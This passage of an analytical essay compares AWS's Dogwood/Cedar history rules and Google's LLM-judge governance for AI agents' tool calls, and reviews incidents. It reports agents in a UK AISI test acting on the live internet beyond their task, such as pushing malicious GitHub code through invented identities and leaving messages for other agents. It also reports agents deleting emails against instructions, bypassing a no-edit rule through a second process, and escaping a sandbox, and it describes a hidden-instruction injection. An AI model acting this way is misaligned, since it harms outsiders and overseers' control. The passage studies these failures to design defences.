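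That choice would change the result in the earlier example of the shop with a $500 cap. If the blocked $100 request counts, the final $50 request brings the total to $600, so the monitor would block it too. Counting only completed refunds fails when requests arrive at the same time, so neither method can replace a ledger that reserves money for approved refunds.

### Rules about order and history

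When an agent requests an action, AgentCore records an event, and it records another when the tool succeeds or fails. InfoQ explains that Dogwood evaluates a condition on these events first and passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact. Suppose the shop wants a manager to approve any refund above $100. With the names simplified, the rule could be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
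when { context.input.amount > 100 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"AskManager"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule blocks a large refund unless a manager approved one for the same order number in the past 30 minutes. The approval does not cover a particular amount, so the agent could describe a $120 refund to the manager and then pay $400. The shop could prevent this by requiring the amounts to match too.

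Dogwood also offers an indirect way to check ownership. The shop could let the agent refund only orders that a lookup tool returned earlier in the session, and program that tool to return only the logged-in customer's orders. The ownership check would then depend on the lookup tool working correctly.

Authorisation rules for AI agents are easy to get wrong. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives seven sample policies for an invented private bank, and the code for at least three of them does not do what their English descriptions require.

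| Requirement | What the published rule does |
|---|---|
| An agent may trade only in a portfolio that the client's profile lists | Compares the profile number with an earlier lookup and never checks the portfolio number |
| Trades in one session may not exceed $60,000 | Adds up a "cost" field from requests for market prices, not from trades |
| The agent may not trade once the human adviser has been inactive for 15 minutes | Permits trades only if the adviser has been inactive for 15 minutes |

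One rule can also allow a trade that another was meant to limit, because all seven policies use permit rules and Cedar and Dogwood need only one matching permit to allow an action. Suppose the agent attempts a $30,000 trade without the approval required for trades over $25,000. If it looked up a market price ten seconds earlier, the rule about fresh prices permits the trade, and no forbid rule blocks it. The inverted rule about the adviser is worse, because it permits a trade of any size once the adviser has been away for 15 minutes. AWS's drafting tool avoids the problem of one permit bypassing another's limit by turning limits into forbid rules.

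The bank is fictional, so nobody lost money, and a company would presumably test its rules before using them. But the examples come from engineers at the company that created the language, and Cedar's automated analysis does not work on history conditions, so the reader has to find such mistakes by hand or with tests.

Even a correct history rule can fail if events reach the record too late. AWS has a sample rule that makes each approval valid for one transfer, by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval. If an agent sends two transfers in quick succession, the first may not have completed when the gateway checks the second, so one approval could cover both. If the rule checked for requested transfers instead, each transfer would block itself. AWS tells developers to wait for a response before sending any call that depends on it, but an agent under an attacker's influence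 might not wait.

Changing a history rule also ends every active session under that set of rules. An agent then has to start a new session with an empty history, so one that had used most of a $60,000 limit would get the full amount again.

AWS released Dogwood as open source, but according to InfoQ, the free interpreter is meant for testing, not production. To run Dogwood outside AgentCore, a company would have to supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticate every event, store the history durably and keep each customer's history separate. AWS also plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. By the earlier theorems, a gate that can only allow or block can't enforce such rules, so I expect them to produce alerts instead.

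### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's product leaves the rules in English. Google Cloud gives the example of a rule that forbids automatic refunds above $75. If the customer-service agent's model proposes refunding an $89 order, a second language model reads the proposal, the rule and the conversation, and rejects the call. The second model also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and a call has to pass both checks. This second check is on by default, even if nobody has written any rules.

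Google's gateway acts earlier than AWS's product. It intercepts the model's response before the agent's software receives it, and replaces a forbidden tool call with a refusal. The judge therefore has access to the user's request and the conversation, which AgentCore's Cedar rules do not use. But the agent's software could still fail to carry out an approved call as written, or make calls that the model never proposed, so other controls have to cover those cases.

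*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's main example, a finance team's agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. The only written rule restricts unreleased quarterly results to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In the third case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete drafts from the Forecasts folder. After the agent reads the document, its model proposes the deletion, and the judge blocks the call because the user never asked for it.

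That last case is the best argument for the design. The agent needs permission to delete drafts, so a simple rule about the tool would allow the call. An exact rule could require the user's confirmation, but only if its author had foreseen this danger. The judge can compare any action with the user's request, including ones nobody anticipated. It can also try to apply rules that Dogwood's drafting tool would reject, such as the one about a customer's best financial interest.

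The design is less convincing for the $75 limit, which ordinary software can check exactly. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says the judge's verdicts "may vary" and recommends a trial without enforcement first. Neither Google's overview nor Pogorelec gives an error rate. In tests of other judges, Ray found large differences between models and between test datasets, so a company would need to measure the judge on its own agent.

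The judge also gets its facts from text. Google tells companies to put any fact a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions. One sample rule allows shipping only to previously validated addresses. A program could check the address database, but the judge has to look for evidence of validation in the conversation, where a false statement might lead it to allow the shipment.

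People who write rules in English must also do more to keep them consistent. Google Cloud tells them to avoid weak wording such as "Try to avoid" and to check that a rule for the whole agent doesn't set a different dollar limit from a rule for one tool. Automated analysis can find many such contradictions in Cedar rules, but it can't determine which limit the company intended.

Google's monitor also misses some traffic, including responses that the model streams, or sends piece by piece as it generates them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* adds that the agent must use a supported model provider and that developers must connect it to the gateway when they deploy it. To connect an agent that is already running, they have to deploy it again. The sample configuration at least follows default deny, because it sets the gateway to block traffic if the judge is unavailable.

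Google presents the product as an addition to ordinary access controls, not a replacement. AWS's design isn't purely exact either, since Dogwood rules can call content filters. The shop could sensibly use exact rules to check the owner, amount and payment method of a refund, and a judge to check whether an email fits what the customer asked. The judge could block calls that the exact rules allow, but could never approve one that they forbid.

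### Agents that attacked real targets during a test

Reported incidents can show what happens when authorisation rules are missing, but not how often agents cause harm or how much harm monitors prevent. People publish the cases they notice and find striking, and they rarely report refused tool calls.

The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to attack a simulated network to complete a challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

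In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to strangers, and one left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found those messages and reused that agent's accounts. AISI found no resulting harm.

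The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters, the task was unusually hard, and the runs influenced each other. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The agents did not break out of their test environment, and their actions were therefore within their technical permissions, which were too broad for the task. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* contrasts this with another incident that month, in which an agent escaped its sandbox, a failure of isolation that no rule on tool calls would have fixed.

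### Instructions that agents ignored

Evidence about agents in everyday use is weaker. Milli Chronicle (2026) reports on a collection of incidents involving systems from several large AI companies. In one, an agent deleted and archived many emails without the user's consent, and acknowledged that this violated explicit instructions. In another, an agent that had been told not to change some code created a second process to change it.

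An agent's admission is poor evidence of what it did or why, since a language model can produce a plausible confession to something that never happened. The mail server's records would be more reliable. If the reports are accurate, both users had already given the model the right rule as an instruction, rather than setting it in software that would enforce it.

| Act | Rule that would have forbidden it | Where software could check it | Had anyone written the rule? |
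|---|---|---|---|
| Sending files to strangers during the AISI test | Connect only to the test network and approved download sites | Network | Not for this test |
| Proposing malicious code on GitHub | Download from GitHub, but create or change nothing there | A proxy that can read each web request | Not for this test, though some of the activity broke GitHub's terms of service |
| Deleting emails | Delete nothing without the user's confirmation | Tool gateway or mail service | As an instruction to the agent |
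| Changing code through a second process | Keep the folder read-only for every process | Operating system | As an instruction to the agent |

### Rules for the AISI test

The task was to attack computers, so AISI could not have solved the problem by forbidding attacks. The rule had to distinguish between targets, which is fairly easy at the network level because the simulated machines have known addresses and a monitor can block connections to all others.

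GitHub is harder to restrict because agents may have a good reason to download tools from it, and a check on the site's name can't distinguish a download from a proposed code change. AISI could have supplied the tools in advance and blocked the site, or used a proxy that reads each request and refuses any that would create an account or post something.

A gateway like AWS's would not have been enough by itself, because an agent with open internet access can reach outside services without calling the gateway's tools. A judge like Google's might have flagged the fake identities, since the task did not ask for them. But in some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that solving the challenge required going beyond the intended limits. A judge that compared its actions with the same prompt might have reached the same conclusion.

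It is also unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the case its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions. Whether the model knew matters a great deal for judging this behaviour but less for preventing it, because a network rule blocks the connection whether the agent believes its target is real or part of a game.

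People stopped the malicious code. The maintainer rejected it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. They did better than one would expect from the figures on approval fatigue, but the maintainer was reviewing an unfamiliar contribution, not approving one of many requests from a trusted assistant. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

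AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agents had already been acting outside the test for three days, since 25 July. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. For this one, it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.
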